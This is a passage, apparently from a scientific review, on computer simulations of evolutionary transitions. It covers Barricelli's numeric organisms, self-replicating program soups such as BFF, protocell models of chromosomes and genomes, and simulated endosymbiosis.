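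Barricelli also saw crossover, the exchange of genes between two parents, although the rules did not include sexual reproduction. When 9, −11, 1, −7 stood to the left of 5, −11, 1, −3, the offspring between them was 5, −11, 1, −7. With the parents in the opposite order it was 9, −11, 1, −3, and crossing these two offspring gave back the original parents. In another test he deleted a large fraction of the numbers in five neighbouring copies of an organism. Together they restored the pattern within a few generations, which none of them could have done alone.

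In longer runs on the Princeton computer, which had room for rows of 512 numbers, a single primitive organism usually filled the row within a few hundred generations. Its copies fitted together without the collisions that produce mutations, so evolution stopped. Other runs ended in disorder, apparently after a parasite had killed its host and then starved.

Barricelli overcame this by making the world uneven. He applied different mutation rules to different stretches of the row, ran several worlds in parallel, and exchanged segments between them every 200 or 500 generations. One such experiment in 1956 lasted 5,000 generations. After generation 1,800, its dominant organisms acquired a repeating pattern 72 genes long, and change slowed. In a competition, the form from generation 5,000 eliminated its ancestor from generation 1,800 in fewer than 30 generations, so the lineage had become better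 at surviving in that world. But Barricelli admitted that he did not fully understand why the method worked, and that it would more likely fail than succeed with any other combination of rules.

Barricelli's numbers form wholes that reproduce and have offspring resembling them, without any rule about wholes. This was a substantial achievement for 1953, but it falls short of a major transition because the numbers were never independent. The programmer had set the rules so that a lone number could not multiply. The system therefore does not meet the criterion of Ashford, Sakallioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiogenesis*, who count a union as symbiogenesis only if the replicators that join were previously independent.

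One of his organisms comes closer. It formed after generation 2,000, when an organism of the dominant type, which he called Q, combined with a different species, S, whose genes were even numbers. Its genes came alternately from Q and S. Both partners were already reproducing patterns, so the merger was not a product of the symbiosis rule alone. The combined organism survived for a long time alongside the plain Q-organisms, until they eradicated it after generation 4,000. The Q line evidently did not need S, so the partners were not mutually dependent.

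### The replication of 2026

Barricelli reported most of these results as printed rows of numbers, with little measurement. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, reprogrammed his system at a workshop. They placed ten random numbers in the middle of rows of 256 squares and left squares empty where numbers collided. Repeating patterns formed and spread as Barricelli had described. Crowded starting rows lost most of their numbers to collisions and then recovered, while sparse ones filled up gradually.

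The replication covers less than Barricelli originally claimed. Ashford and colleagues counted occupied squares and measured how much information one generation carries about another, but they did not track individual symbioorganisms. They only outlined an experiment on self-repair, in which a stray number would collide with an organism from various distances. The evidence for parasites, repair and improvement over thousands of generations is therefore still Barricelli's own.

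Ashford and colleagues also built the two-dimensional version that Barricelli had mentioned but apparently never ran. Each cell holds a pair of integers that says how far to move across and down, and the other rules are the same. From a grid that was 80 per cent empty, the numbers organised themselves into denser fields of repeating patterns that spread in waves. They judged this by eye, so the result shows little more than that the basic effect also occurs in two dimensions.

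Another experiment followed up Barricelli's later idea of replacing arithmetic with DNA-like rules. In a simulated mixture of the four DNA letters, strands could grow at one end, pair with complementary strands, and split once fully paired. Identical stretches of six to eight letters became common in many of 50 runs with all three rules, but rarely with growth alone. Pairing followed by splitting is a way of copying, so the rules again include reproduction from the start.

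### Computational Life

Barricelli saw no problem in the origin of self-copying units, since many chemical reactions make products that speed up the reaction itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked how copying could start in a world where nothing copies itself. Ray had avoided this question in Tierra by writing the ancestor program by hand.

Their main system, BFF, is a soup of 131,072 programs, or tapes, each 64 bytes long and initially random. Its language extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and open or close a loop. Instructions and data share the tape, so a program can overwrite itself or whatever lies next to it.

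In each round, or epoch, the simulator draws pairs of tapes at random. It joins each pair into one tape of 128 bytes, runs it as a single program up to a fixed limit, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup with any changes. There is no score, goal or command for reproduction. By default, 0.024 per cent of the bytes also mutate.

For a long time the soup showed little visible change. Then, in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, it changed abruptly within 16,000 epochs, and copies of one program filled it. One of these programs is a loop. On each pass, one head moves a step to the right, the other moves a step to the left from the far end of the neighbouring tape, and the program copies one byte from the first head's position to the second's. The neighbouring tape thus receives the program backwards, but the copy works just as well because the program reads the same in both directions.

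Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defined high-order entropy to detect takeovers without knowing in advance what a replicator would look like. It is $H - K/n$, where $H$ is the entropy of the soup's individual bytes, $n$ is the soup's length and $K$ is the length of the soup's shortest description, which they estimated with a file compressor. Random bytes do not compress, so a fresh soup scores about zero. A soup full of copies of one string of varied bytes compresses well and scores high.

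Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then asked where the replicators came from. Takeovers were about as common without mutation as with it, and they occurred in about half the runs when the sequence of pairings was also fixed. Replicators already present in the random starting soup should have shown up early, but only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent of runs seeded with a single hand-written replicator. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

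The experiments show that interaction is enough to produce replicators, but not that it is better than chance at finding them, because a soup visibly changes only after a replicator has spread, and many replicators die before then. For instance, the left-hand tape in a pair can overwrite a replicator on the right before the replicator has run a single instruction.

The same thing happened in other languages. In a version of Forth that permits a one-byte replicator, replicators took over in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. Among 16-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s processor, one type of replicator displaced another several times. Replicators also evolved in soups without separate tapes, where execution began at random points on a single strip of 65,536 bytes. These replicators were stretches of code whose boundaries the programmer had not set. Many had a long idle section before the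 working part, probably because execution that starts in the middle of the working part usually fails.

No self-replicator arose in billions of executions of SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, or of a modified version of it. The shortest replicators that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version, and both spread quickly when introduced by hand. The length of the shortest replicator seems to matter a great deal, though they doubt that it is the only factor.

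The ability to carry out any computation does not guarantee self-replication. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a simple grid world that has this ability and proved that no non-trivial pattern in it can replicate. Its computing elements mark the cells they leave, and any element that enters another's marked territory halts. Each element can compute forever inside its own territory, but information never passes between elements, and a pattern cannot copy itself without that exchange.

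### The claim for symbiogenesis

Agüera y Arcas drew a larger conclusion from the soups, that life is computation that grows more complex through symbiosis. This is how the Berggruen Institute summarises his thesis in *What Is Life*, its announcement of his book of that title. His Nautilus essay *In the Beginning There Was Computation* describes an early BFF run in which imperfect replicators appeared almost at once, copying of whole tapes set in sharply after about 6 million interactions, and several more "symbiotic" increases in complexity followed.

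Second-hand notes on one of his talks, on the site Stellar Moments, describe the mechanism. Even a random soup contains programs with one working copy instruction, and each of these programs copies at least one byte somewhere. The bytes are, in effect, tiny replicators. Sometimes two end up side by side and copy better together than apart, and from then on they copy as a unit. These units join in turn, until one copies the whole tape. On this account, complex programs come from fusion, not mutation.

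If this account is right, the appearance of a whole-tape replicator would be the last of a long series of spontaneous transitions, in a system whose programmer supplied no command for merging and no reward for it. That would be a remarkable result for the study of major transitions. The account can also be tested. If replicators are built by merging smaller ones, a process that cannot merge anything should produce them only with great difficulty, and a ban on merging should stop them from appearing.

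### What the soup adds to chance

In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, tested both predictions in *BFF*. A detector that examines a single program made the tests possible, because it removed the need to wait for a takeover. The detector runs the program beside a tape of random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and continues for five generations in several independent lines. If at least 48 of the 64 positions still agree across enough of the lines, the program counts as a replicator. Any threshold above about 20 gave similar results.

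The first replicator in the soup appeared after an average of about 5 million tested programs, counting both tapes after every interaction. Knierim and colleagues compared this with two processes in which programs never interact. One generates new random programs, and the other starts from random programs and mutates a small fraction of their bytes in every round. Knierim and colleagues repeated each process with different probabilities for the byte values.

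| How byte values are drawn | Programs tested per replicator, fresh programs | Programs tested per replicator, mutating 1 byte in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half inert bytes | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

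The soup needed fewer programs than uniform random sampling but far more than the best tuned sampling. The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one tape-length apart, so that a copy lands in the right place. Knierim and colleagues conclude that tuned random mutation finds replicators at least as well as interaction between programs does.

How much this shows depends on which comparison one thinks fair. The person who chose the value 64 knew what a replicator needs, and the soup had no such help. In the dialect that the team mainly used, an interaction changes between 1% and 2% of bytes before a takeover. At the 1% rate, mutation with uniform odds needed 440 million programs, and even mutation with the soup's own byte frequencies needed 19 million. The soup does well by that comparison. But the odds in the table's third row include little of a replicator's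 design. They only make instructions common, and that was enough to beat the soup even with gradual mutation. The soup's advantage over blind chance may come largely from making useful bytes more common, which does not require any replicators to fuse.

The experiment on merging bears more directly on the claim. Knierim and colleagues define a merger as the copying of two or more consecutive bytes that have never been copied together before. Mergers of earlier mergers form a family tree. Its depth is the number of rounds of combination behind a string, and its width is the number of different strings that went into it. The team limited either depth or width, cancelling any interaction that exceeded the limit and returning both tapes unchanged.

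Replicators still appeared, and even a ceiling of 2 only slowed their arrival somewhat. When copying was forbidden altogether, programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, yet about 40 per cent of runs had produced a replicator after 50 million epochs. The ceiling did, however, keep the replicators from filling the soup.

The definition of a merger casts doubt on the symbiogenesis account's claim that fusion explains how replicators spread, even if it does not explain how they originate. Copying bytes that have never been copied together counts as a merger, so a new replicator's first copy of itself is a merger, and so is its first copy after a mutation. A limit on mergers can therefore block ordinary reproduction and keep replicators from filling the soup, whether or not fusion matters.

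Knierim and colleagues show that replicators in BFF need not be assembled from smaller replicators, though some may still arise that way. Their experiments do not address mitochondria or what happens in a soup after replicators take over. They still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer think that pairs of BFF programs are a good model of it, and they regard finding a good one as an open problem.

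### Copying and problem solving together

Major transitions depend more on what happens after the first replicator appears than on how it arose. In another July 2026 study, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, gave the programs something to do besides copying. Barricelli had tried something similar by letting two organisms that competed for the same place play a simple board game for it, and their play improved over the generations.

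Cicala and colleagues placed more than half a million 32-byte Z80 programs on 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial. In every epoch, the system tested whether each program could compute its grid's polynomial for three random inputs. A program that passed was chosen for an interaction with probability 1, minus a deduction for slow computation, and one that failed was chosen with probability 0.3. Passing did not cause a program to be copied, so one that could solve its polynomial but not copy itself was soon overwritten by a program that could copy itself.

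Self-replication and arithmetic both emerged from random bytes within a million epochs, often in the same program. The first replicators to spread used pairs of instructions that each copied two bytes to the neighbouring tape. The instructions needed to copy a full tape this way fill the whole tape, leaving no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as these programs spread. Replicators built around a single block-copy instruction, LDIR, later replaced them. LDIR needs only a few bytes of preparation, and the number of solved tasks rose after these replicators took over.

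This replacement also happened without the tasks, though more slowly, because replicators based on LDIR survive mutation better. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, a different compact replicator evolved, a loop that copied one byte per pass. In this case the tasks were decisive, and without them the loop had not fully replaced the old replicators after ten million epochs.

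When slow work was penalized, programs evolved to behave differently during the test and during an interaction, which saved steps. Populations that faced only one hard polynomial in isolation never solved it, even when partial progress was rewarded. Hard polynomials were solved only when 5 per cent of pairings were open to partners from any grid, which let solutions to easy problems reach the grids with difficult ones. This closely parallels Barricelli's 1956 finding that exchange between unlike worlds kept his evolution going.

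The programmers of this soup supplied the tapes, the pairing, the test, its reward, and the 32 grids. They did not supply copying, and the way programs copy changed under selection, which is an advance on systems that copy their organisms for them. Still, one kind of program replaced another. The thing that reproduced was a single 32-byte tape both before and after, and no two replicators became parts of a third.

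### A replicator is not yet a transition

The argument for counting the first replicator as a major transition is that the system changes sharply when it appears. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use its appearance to divide "pre-life" from "life", and their plots clearly show when replicators take over. One could add that a transition may consist of a new medium of heredity, and that a soup has no stable heredity until something in it copies itself.

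But a new medium of heredity replaces an old one, as DNA probably replaced RNA. In a random soup, nothing is inherited before the first replicator appears, so its appearance starts heredity and is not a transition from one form of heredity to another. The other half of the definition fits even less well, because it requires units that used to reproduce independently, and a random soup has none unless single bytes count. Single bytes would have counted if the fusion account had held up, since a whole-tape replicator would then have been a union of smaller ones. That account is no longer needed to explain the result, so a program that copies itself is better understood as the precondition of a transition. Both lists of transitions on Earth also begin with molecules that already replicate.

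BFF also has an obstacle that more computer time would not remove. After every interaction the simulator cuts the joined tape at the same point, so two replicators can never become one longer replicator. They could only work together as separate tapes, or each give up part of its 64 bytes to make room for the other. Barricelli's patterns could grow as long as the row allowed, but the numbers in them were not independent to begin with. A soup would pass the test if two programs, each shown by a detector like Knierim's to copy itself alone, gave rise to descendants that could copy themselves only together. The long strip of 65,536 bytes seems a more promising place to look for this because it is never cut.

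## Simulated compartments, chromosomes and endosymbiosis

A soup of random programs has to produce replicators before any of them can join together. Biologists who study a particular transition usually skip that stage. Their models start just before the transition, as does the experiment Turney proposed in 2018. They might begin, for instance, with separate genes inside a protocell or two kinds of cell living side by side. Theorists of the origin of life have worked this way since at least 1987. The models concentrate on the formation of a genome in early protocells and the merger of two cells that led to eukaryotes.

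### The hypercycle and its parasites

Copying errors limited how much information an early replicator could carry. In a molecule that is too long, mutations destroy information faster than selection can restore it. Several short molecules could carry more together, but they compete for the same building blocks, and the one that copies fastest drives out the rest. In the 1970s Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a way for them to coexist, the hypercycle. It is a ring in which each molecule helps to copy the next. No member can outgrow the others for long, because its growth depends on the member before it.

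In the simplest version, the amount $x_i$ of molecule $i$ changes as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(k_i\,x_{i-1} - \phi)$$

where $k_i$ measures how well molecule $i$ uses its predecessor's help and $\phi$ is a rate of loss that is the same for every molecule. Now add a parasite that takes help from molecule $i-1$ and gives none to anybody. It obeys the same equation with its own rate $k_p$, so the ratio of parasite to molecule $i$ grows at the relative rate $(k_p - k_i)\,x_{i-1}$. Whenever $k_p$ is larger than $k_i$, the parasite replaces molecule $i$. Molecule $i+1$ then loses its helper and the ring collapses, which also kills the parasite.

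Replicases are molecules that speed up the copying of other molecules. In a well-mixed solution, a replicase helps sequences with and without replicase activity equally, so selection does not favour it. *Selection for Replicases in Protocells* (Bianconi, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) shows that selection can favour replicases inside protocells that divide.

### Selection among compartments

Szathmáry and Demeter introduced the stochastic corrector model in 1987. Each protocell in the model contains several kinds of unlinked gene and needs all of them to grow. Genes that copy faster become more common inside each protocell, which shifts the mixture away from the balance that is best for the protocell. When the protocell divides, each gene molecule goes to one daughter or the other at random, so some daughters get a better balance than their parent had, and these grow and divide sooner.

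Suppose gene A has outgrown gene B, and a protocell about to divide has six copies of A and two of B. Each daughter has a 16 per cent chance of receiving both copies of B and one to three copies of A, which would bring it closer to balance than its parent. If protocells compete strongly enough, the descendants of these daughters make up for the damage that competition between genes does inside each protocell.

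The same mechanism removes parasites. In one test, Szilágyi and colleagues made a quarter of all genes useless to the protocell and let them copy 50 per cent faster than the others. The parasites began to decline in the second generation of protocells and had almost disappeared after about 16. One reason they declined so far is that the model had no mutations that turned working genes into new parasites.

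Random division leaves many daughters without one of the genes they need, and they die. If a cell has three copies each of ten kinds of gene, only 26 per cent of daughters get a complete set. That is about one viable daughter for every two divisions, so the population dies out. Having more copies reduces these losses, but Szilágyi and colleagues point out that it also dilutes the effect of good mutations and lets harmful ones build up. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* therefore treats the model as evidence that a protocell with separate genes can survive, but doubts that it could have more than a handful of kinds.

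Random division may have worked better than symmetrical division at the earliest stages, according to a model by the biologist Eugene Koonin that Cowing (2026) presents in *The First Major Transition*. Koonin supposes that protocells with a metabolism came before replicators, which entered as selfish elements and later became useful. In his model, protocells with replicators can outcompete those without only if replication becomes coupled to protocell division.

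### When is a chromosome worth its cost?

Linking genes reduces the losses at division, especially when there are few copies. Suppose a protocell has two copies each of genes A and B after replication. A given daughter receives each gene with probability 3/4, so it receives both with probability 9/16. If the protocell instead has two chromosomes, each with one A and one B, that probability is 3/4. Linkage therefore raises the average number of viable daughters per division from 1.125 to 1.5.

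However, linked genes are copied more slowly. The harshest assumption is that a two-gene chromosome doubles the whole time between divisions, so protocells with separate genes divide twice while protocells with chromosomes divide once. If viable daughters always restore the original number of copies before they divide, a lineage multiplies over that time as follows.

| Copies of each gene before division | Daughters with both genes, unlinked | Daughters with both genes, linked | Growth of unlinked lineage (two divisions) | Growth of linked lineage (one division) |
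|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 77% | 88% | 2.34 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 88% | 94% | 3.09 | 1.88 |

On this assumption, linkage is an advantage only when there are two copies of each gene. Slower copying probably harms a protocell less than assumed, because the protocell's growth also depends on its metabolism. In the model of Szilágyi and colleagues, slower copying matters only in the competition between genes inside a protocell.

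Chromosomes spread in their simulations even though the protocells started with only separate genes. In one example, protocells needed three genes, A, B and C, and divided when they had 21 genes. At equilibrium, 49 per cent of all genes were on three-gene chromosomes, mostly ABC, 21 per cent were on six-gene chromosomes such as ABCABC, and 6 per cent were still single. When the protocells divided at 12 genes, the long chromosomes became rarer, because a protocell with only two of them leaves one daughter empty half the time. Linkage also let a protocell maintain more kinds of gene.

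As a control, Szilágyi and colleagues made protocells share their genes and chromosomes evenly between daughters. Linkage then became almost neutral, and no type of chromosome dominated. Chromosomes therefore spread because division is random, which agrees with the calculation above.

The program itself supplied the joining of genes. In every step it could link two randomly chosen molecules with a small probability, 1 per cent in the standard runs, and it could also break chromosomes. Some other models allow less. A reviewer of *Circularity and self-cleavage as a strategy for the emergence of a chromosome* objected that its simulations only tested whether chromosomes could survive once introduced, and asked whether they could also emerge where there were none. Szilágyi and colleagues show that they can if a chemical reaction occasionally joins genes. Whether real molecules would do so is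 a question for chemistry. *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* reports that such a linkage arose during experimental evolution in the laboratory.

### A genome separates from its catalysts

In modern cells, the genome stores information but does not catalyse reactions, while enzymes, which are present in far more copies, catalyse reactions but do not pass on genetic information. Early RNA probably did both jobs. In *The origin of a primordial genome through spontaneous symmetry breaking*, Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Kaneko (2017) asked whether the two jobs could separate without selection for the separation itself.

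Copying an RNA strand produces its complement, so every molecule in their model has a plus strand and a minus strand, and both can catalyse. Around 100 protocells contain these replicators and the substrate used to build copies. A replicator cannot serve as a template while it is copying another strand, so within a protocell the replicators that catalyse least leave the most copies. But substrate moves freely between protocells, and those with faster catalysts use it up, draw in more and grow at the expense of the others. A protocell divides at random once it contains a set number of particles, *V*. Every replicator begins with the maximum catalytic activity, and each copying has a 1 per cent chance of altering it.

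| Particles at division (*V*) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 650 | Both strands remain almost fully catalytic |
| 700 to 7,500 | One strand catalyses, and the other serves only as a template |
| 8,000 or more | Both strands lose their activity, and the protocells die out |

Selection between protocells dominates when protocells are small, and selection within them dominates when they are very large. Surprisingly, at intermediate sizes, where neither dominates, one strand becomes the template and the other the catalyst, with the roles assigned at random. Protocells then benefit from having more of the catalytic strand, and the template strand becomes rarer, with about three copies for every seven of the catalytic strand across most of this range.

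Takeuchi and colleagues traced the separation to the supply of mutations. Once one strand has lost all its activity, further mutations affecting that activity no longer matter, which leaves less variation for selection within protocells to act on. This slows the decline of the other strand enough for selection between protocells to keep it catalytic. The shortage of templates also helps, because chance has a larger effect in a small population. By their formula, a ratio of three to seven reduces the effective population size to 84 per cent of its value at equal numbers. A protocell in which most replicators have decayed sometimes recovers because the few that survive happen to be good catalysts.

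Several controls support this explanation. When copying took no time, so that acting as a catalyst did not disadvantage a replicator, the two strands never evolved different activities, even in protocells of up to 100,000 particles. When the program forced both strands to have identical activities, protocells survived only up to a *V* of 2,000. The strands also evolved different activities in a simpler model and in one that derived a molecule's activity from the predicted folding of its RNA sequence.

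Both strands still had to serve as templates for each other, so information flowed both ways between them. Takeuchi and Kaneko (2019) removed this restriction in *The origin of the central dogma through conflicting multilevel selection*. They used two types of molecule, P and Q, which started out with identical catalytic properties. Either could catalyse the copying of either type and the production of one type from the other. With enough particles per protocell and enough mutation, one type stopped catalysing and became the rarer of the two. It still produced the other type but was no longer produced from it. The ancestors of the surviving molecules were almost always of this template type, so the catalysts had become an evolutionary dead end, like somatic cells in a body or workers in an ant colony.

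The reason is a feedback that Takeuchi and Kaneko derive from Price's equation. If every cost and benefit of catalysis is set to 1, their result reduces to

$$\Delta k_P \approx \sigma^2_{\mathrm{cel}} - \omega_P\,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{mol}}, \qquad \Delta k_Q \approx \sigma^2_{\mathrm{cel}} - \omega_Q\,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{mol}}$$

Here $k_P$ is the average catalytic activity of P, $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{cel}}$ is the variance in activity between protocells, and $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{mol}}$ is the variance within them. The weight $\omega_P$ is the reproductive value of P, roughly its share of the ancestry of future molecules, and the two weights add up to 1.

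While P and Q are alike, each weight is one half, and both activities fall if the variance within protocells is more than twice the variance between them. If P then becomes slightly more catalytic by chance, it spends more time catalysing and leaves fewer copies, so its weight falls. Selection within protocells now acts less strongly on P and more strongly on Q, which widens the difference. In the end Q has no activity, and P has so few lasting descendants that selection within protocells hardly affects its activity.

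This is the most convincing result among the protocell models, because no rule rewards the outcome. Selection between protocells alone would keep both types fully catalytic, while selection within them alone would make both inactive. The change is also fraternal, since a single lineage splits into specialists, whereas a hypercycle joins different lineages. It happens even under low relatedness, where kin selection theory would not predict that molecules help one another. The model assumes that a template cannot influence whether a catalyst copies it or turns it into the other type. A template that could do so might favour its own copying, but Takeuchi and Kaneko exclude this, arguing that nucleic acids do not normally work that way.

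### Endosymbiosis as a way to stop the ground moving

In endosymbiosis one organism lives inside another, as the ancestors of mitochondria came to do. *Artificial symbiogenesis* (1995), by Larry Bull and Terence Fogarty, is an early attempt to find out when evolution favours it. They used the NKC model, in which each of two species has *N* genes. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on *K* other genes in the same genome and *C* genes in the partner species, and is set at random for each combination. A mutation in one species can therefore lower the fitness of the other. In their version, a mutation-like event could join the two species or separate them again.

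Joined pairs did better when *C* was larger than *K*, meaning each species depended more on the other than on its own internal connections. Joining put both species' genes in one genome, so any mutation had to benefit the whole, and neither half had to keep adapting to changes in the other.

Bull (2009), in *Artificial Symbiogenesis and Differing Reproduction Rates*, later criticised two of the assumptions behind this, that the pair had a single genome from the moment of joining and that both species reproduced at the same rate. Mitochondria, by contrast, form a population inside the host and divide on their own schedule. Bull therefore let one species go through several rounds of mutation and selection for each round of the other. The slower species could not keep up with the changes, and its evolution could deteriorate into a random walk. He concluded that a slow host would benefit from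 taking in a fast partner and slowing it down whenever *C* is greater than 1, which he compared to slavery rather than cooperation. He inferred this benefit from simulations of two separate species evolving at different rates, and did not simulate the host taking in its partner.

Bull also moved part of the fast species' genome into the slow one. Moving up to about 30 per cent usually made no significant difference to either species, but at 50 per cent the host did better and the endosymbiont did worse. He suggests that genes could therefore drift to the host in small portions until a single gene is too large a share of the remaining genome to move, which might explain why mitochondria still have between 3 and 67 genes. The model leaves out energy supply and protein transport, which also bear on why mitochondria keep genes.

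### Symbulation: moving in without having to

In the NKC model, neither species has an independent life that it could give up. *Endosymbiosis or Bust*, by Johnson, Welch and colleagues, uses a system called Symbulation, in which both hosts and symbionts can live independently. Each run starts with 10,000 hosts and about 7,000 free-living symbionts. The two populations occupy separate grids, so they do not compete with each other for space. Every organism collects resources, reproduces when it has enough, and passes on its traits with mutations.

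One of these traits, the interaction value, runs from −1 for hostility to +1 for cooperation. Suppose a host and its symbiont both have a value of 0.5, and the host collects 100 units. It gives 50 to the symbiont, which keeps 25 and returns 25. The program multiplies the returned units by five, so the host receives 125 and ends up with 175. A hostile symbiont steals resources instead, and a hostile host spends some of its own on defence. Symbionts also have an infection chance, which starts at zero and can evolve. A free-living symbiont dies if it tries to enter a host and fails.

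Endosymbiosis evolved from this starting point. Over 100,000 time steps, with 31 runs for each setting, it was most common when hosts received 100 units of resources per step and free-living symbionts received 50, which produced five endosymbionts for every free-living symbiont. When resources were very scarce, the symbionts died out, and when they were very plentiful, the hosts multiplied so fast that living inside them gave symbionts no advantage. The symbionts' interaction values stayed at zero in two control experiments, one with fully defended hosts and the other with infections that always failed.

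Endosymbionts did not always help their hosts. They were roughly neutral at the setting with the most endosymbiosis. When hosts received 500 units, endosymbionts became strongly parasitic if free-living symbionts received 50, with an average value of −0.77, and cooperative, at about +0.3, if free-living symbionts received 500 or 1,000. When Johnson and colleagues also let symbionts interact with hosts from outside, endosymbiosis could evolve under a wider range of conditions but was less common where it would have evolved anyway.

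Johnson and colleagues describe their subject as obligate endosymbiosis, in which the partners cannot do without each other, but their results for these runs show a weaker dependence. Even at the most favourable setting, about one symbiont in six was free-living. Hosts and symbionts both waste resources on their partner behaviour when they are alone, so a free symbiont with a value of 0.3 would lose about a third of the resources it takes in. A host or symbiont with a value near 1 would hardly be able to reproduce alone, but the average cooperative endosymbiont had a value far below that.

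### Early eukaryotes that have no choice

In *Obligate endosymbiosis enables genome expansion during eukaryogenesis* (2023), von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel force two cells together at the start and study how the union changes them. One host and one or more symbionts form a holobiont, a compound organism that dies if its host or last symbiont dies. Each partner has its own genome, whose genes switch one another on and off to drive a cycle of growth, genome copying and division. A cell that tries to divide too early dies. There is no fitness score, and holobionts compete for space and nutrients on a grid where some regions are richer than others.

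When the host divides, so does the holobiont, and the new holobiont inherits each symbiont with probability one half. The chromosome problem arises again here, since with two symbionts a quarter of the offspring receive none and die, while with ten fewer than one in a thousand do. But symbionts eat the same nutrients as the host, so too many of them starve it.

Ten runs began with identical, very simple hosts and symbionts and lasted for ten million steps. Three populations died out early. In the other seven, the average number of symbionts rose from under three to between 4.3 and 10.2. In the most successful run, hosts and symbionts kept their numbers in balance without signalling to each other. When there were too many symbionts, nutrients ran short, and the number of symbionts per host fell because the host coped better with scarcity. When there were too few, nutrients became plentiful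 and the symbionts outgrew the host.

Genomes grew larger than those of the free-living cells in an earlier version of the model, partly because selection for rapid copying was weaker. The host ended with the larger genome in four runs and the symbiont in three, but populations in which the host had the larger genome did better. Each partner started with 50 household genes, which stand for everyday functions unrelated to the cell cycle, and the program only required that the two have at least 100 between them. The partner with the more efficient cell cycle tended to slow down to match the other and use the extra time to copy more household genes. This difference in efficiency accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in relative genome size.

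A partner with fewer than 50 household genes depends on the other for part of its upkeep. This dependence evolved, but it matters less than it would in nature because the simulation's rules had already made separation fatal.

*Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis* (von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel, 2024) simulates a host and symbiont whose gene products can leak into each other. Genes can also move between the two genomes, and mutations can add or remove an address label that sends a product to the partner. Leakage was harmful at first, because a foreign product could switch on the wrong stage of the cell cycle. Three of ten populations died out. All seven survivors evolved control through signals or the leakage itself. In two, the host controlled the symbiont, in one the symbiont controlled the host, and in four each controlled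 the other. In runs without leakage, signalling never evolved, although the necessary mutations were possible.

In the population that beat all the others in direct competition, the host had taken control of the symbiont. After 50,000 steps, this population could no longer survive without signals from host to symbiont. By the end, host products did most of the regulation of the symbiont's genes, and each symbiont divided once for every division of the host. Signalling did not reliably give an advantage, though, since two populations from the 2023 experiment, which had no signalling, beat every other signalling population.

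Two-way control produced something closer to a life cycle for the whole holobiont. In one population, the host delayed its division until it had copied its genome and there were enough symbionts for both offspring. A holobiont born with too few symbionts could make up the shortfall before dividing. Under host control it could not, and the numbers stayed in balance only because holobionts with the wrong number of symbionts died or grew slowly.

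Von der Dunk and colleagues think that in most cases the symbiont lost the ability to live apart from its host, because so much of its cell cycle had come to depend on the host. A host that relied on a single symbiont product might still have been able to return to free life by losing that dependency. In one run the host sometimes went dormant and needed products leaking from its symbionts to restart. They did not separate the partners to test whether either could live alone, since the rules count a host without symbionts as dead.

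These runs, which produced the integration most like that of eukaryotes, also began with identical genomes, so one partner's products could easily act on the other's genes. The real partners were less alike, an archaeon and a bacterium. When von der Dunk and colleagues introduced leakage into the seven surviving populations of the 2023 experiment, whose hosts and symbionts had already diverged, the populations shrank by up to two-thirds within 1,000 steps. They adapted by keeping fewer symbionts and did not evolve signalling. Experiments with cells that had evolved separately gave the same result.

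*The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) models how a free-living host and symbiont can become inseparable, using equations instead of simulated organisms. Each partner has two traits that range from 0 to 1. *Q* is how much it relies on the union, and *a* is how closely it ties its reproduction to its partner's. The free host grows at a rate proportional to $1 - Q_H$, the free symbiont at a rate proportional to $1 - Q_S$, and the pair at a rate proportional to $Q_H\,Q_S\,a_H\,a_S$. If all four traits are one half, both partners have given up half of their free growth, but the pair grows at only a sixteenth of its potential rate.

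Athreya and colleagues require complete dependence and fully joint reproduction for a transition. They found that when the environment can support only a limited number of pairs, evolution may stop before reaching one or the other. In the early stages, dependence also arose sooner than joint reproduction. Figs and the wasps that pollinate them, for example, depend on each other completely but do not reproduce as a unit.

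### What the models built in

The table sets what each simulation started with against what it evolved.

| Model | Supplied by the programmer | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Szilágyi and colleagues | Protocells that divide at a set size; occasional joining of genes | Chromosomes with one or more complete sets of genes |
| Takeuchi and colleagues | Protocells; two strands that can both catalyse | One strand that is only a template |
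| Takeuchi and Kaneko | Protocells; two types of molecule, each able to produce the other | One-way flow of information from templates to catalysts |
| *Artificial symbiogenesis* | The event that joins two species; a shared genome afterwards | Persistence of joined pairs when *C* is larger than *K* |
| Johnson and colleagues | Entry into hosts; transfer to the host's offspring; the fivefold benefit | The tendency to enter hosts; theft or cooperation |
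| von der Dunk and colleagues (2023) | A permanent union that reproduces when the host divides | Balanced growth; unequal genomes |
| von der Dunk and colleagues (2024) | The same union, with leakage, gene transfer and address labels | Signalling; host control of the symbiont |

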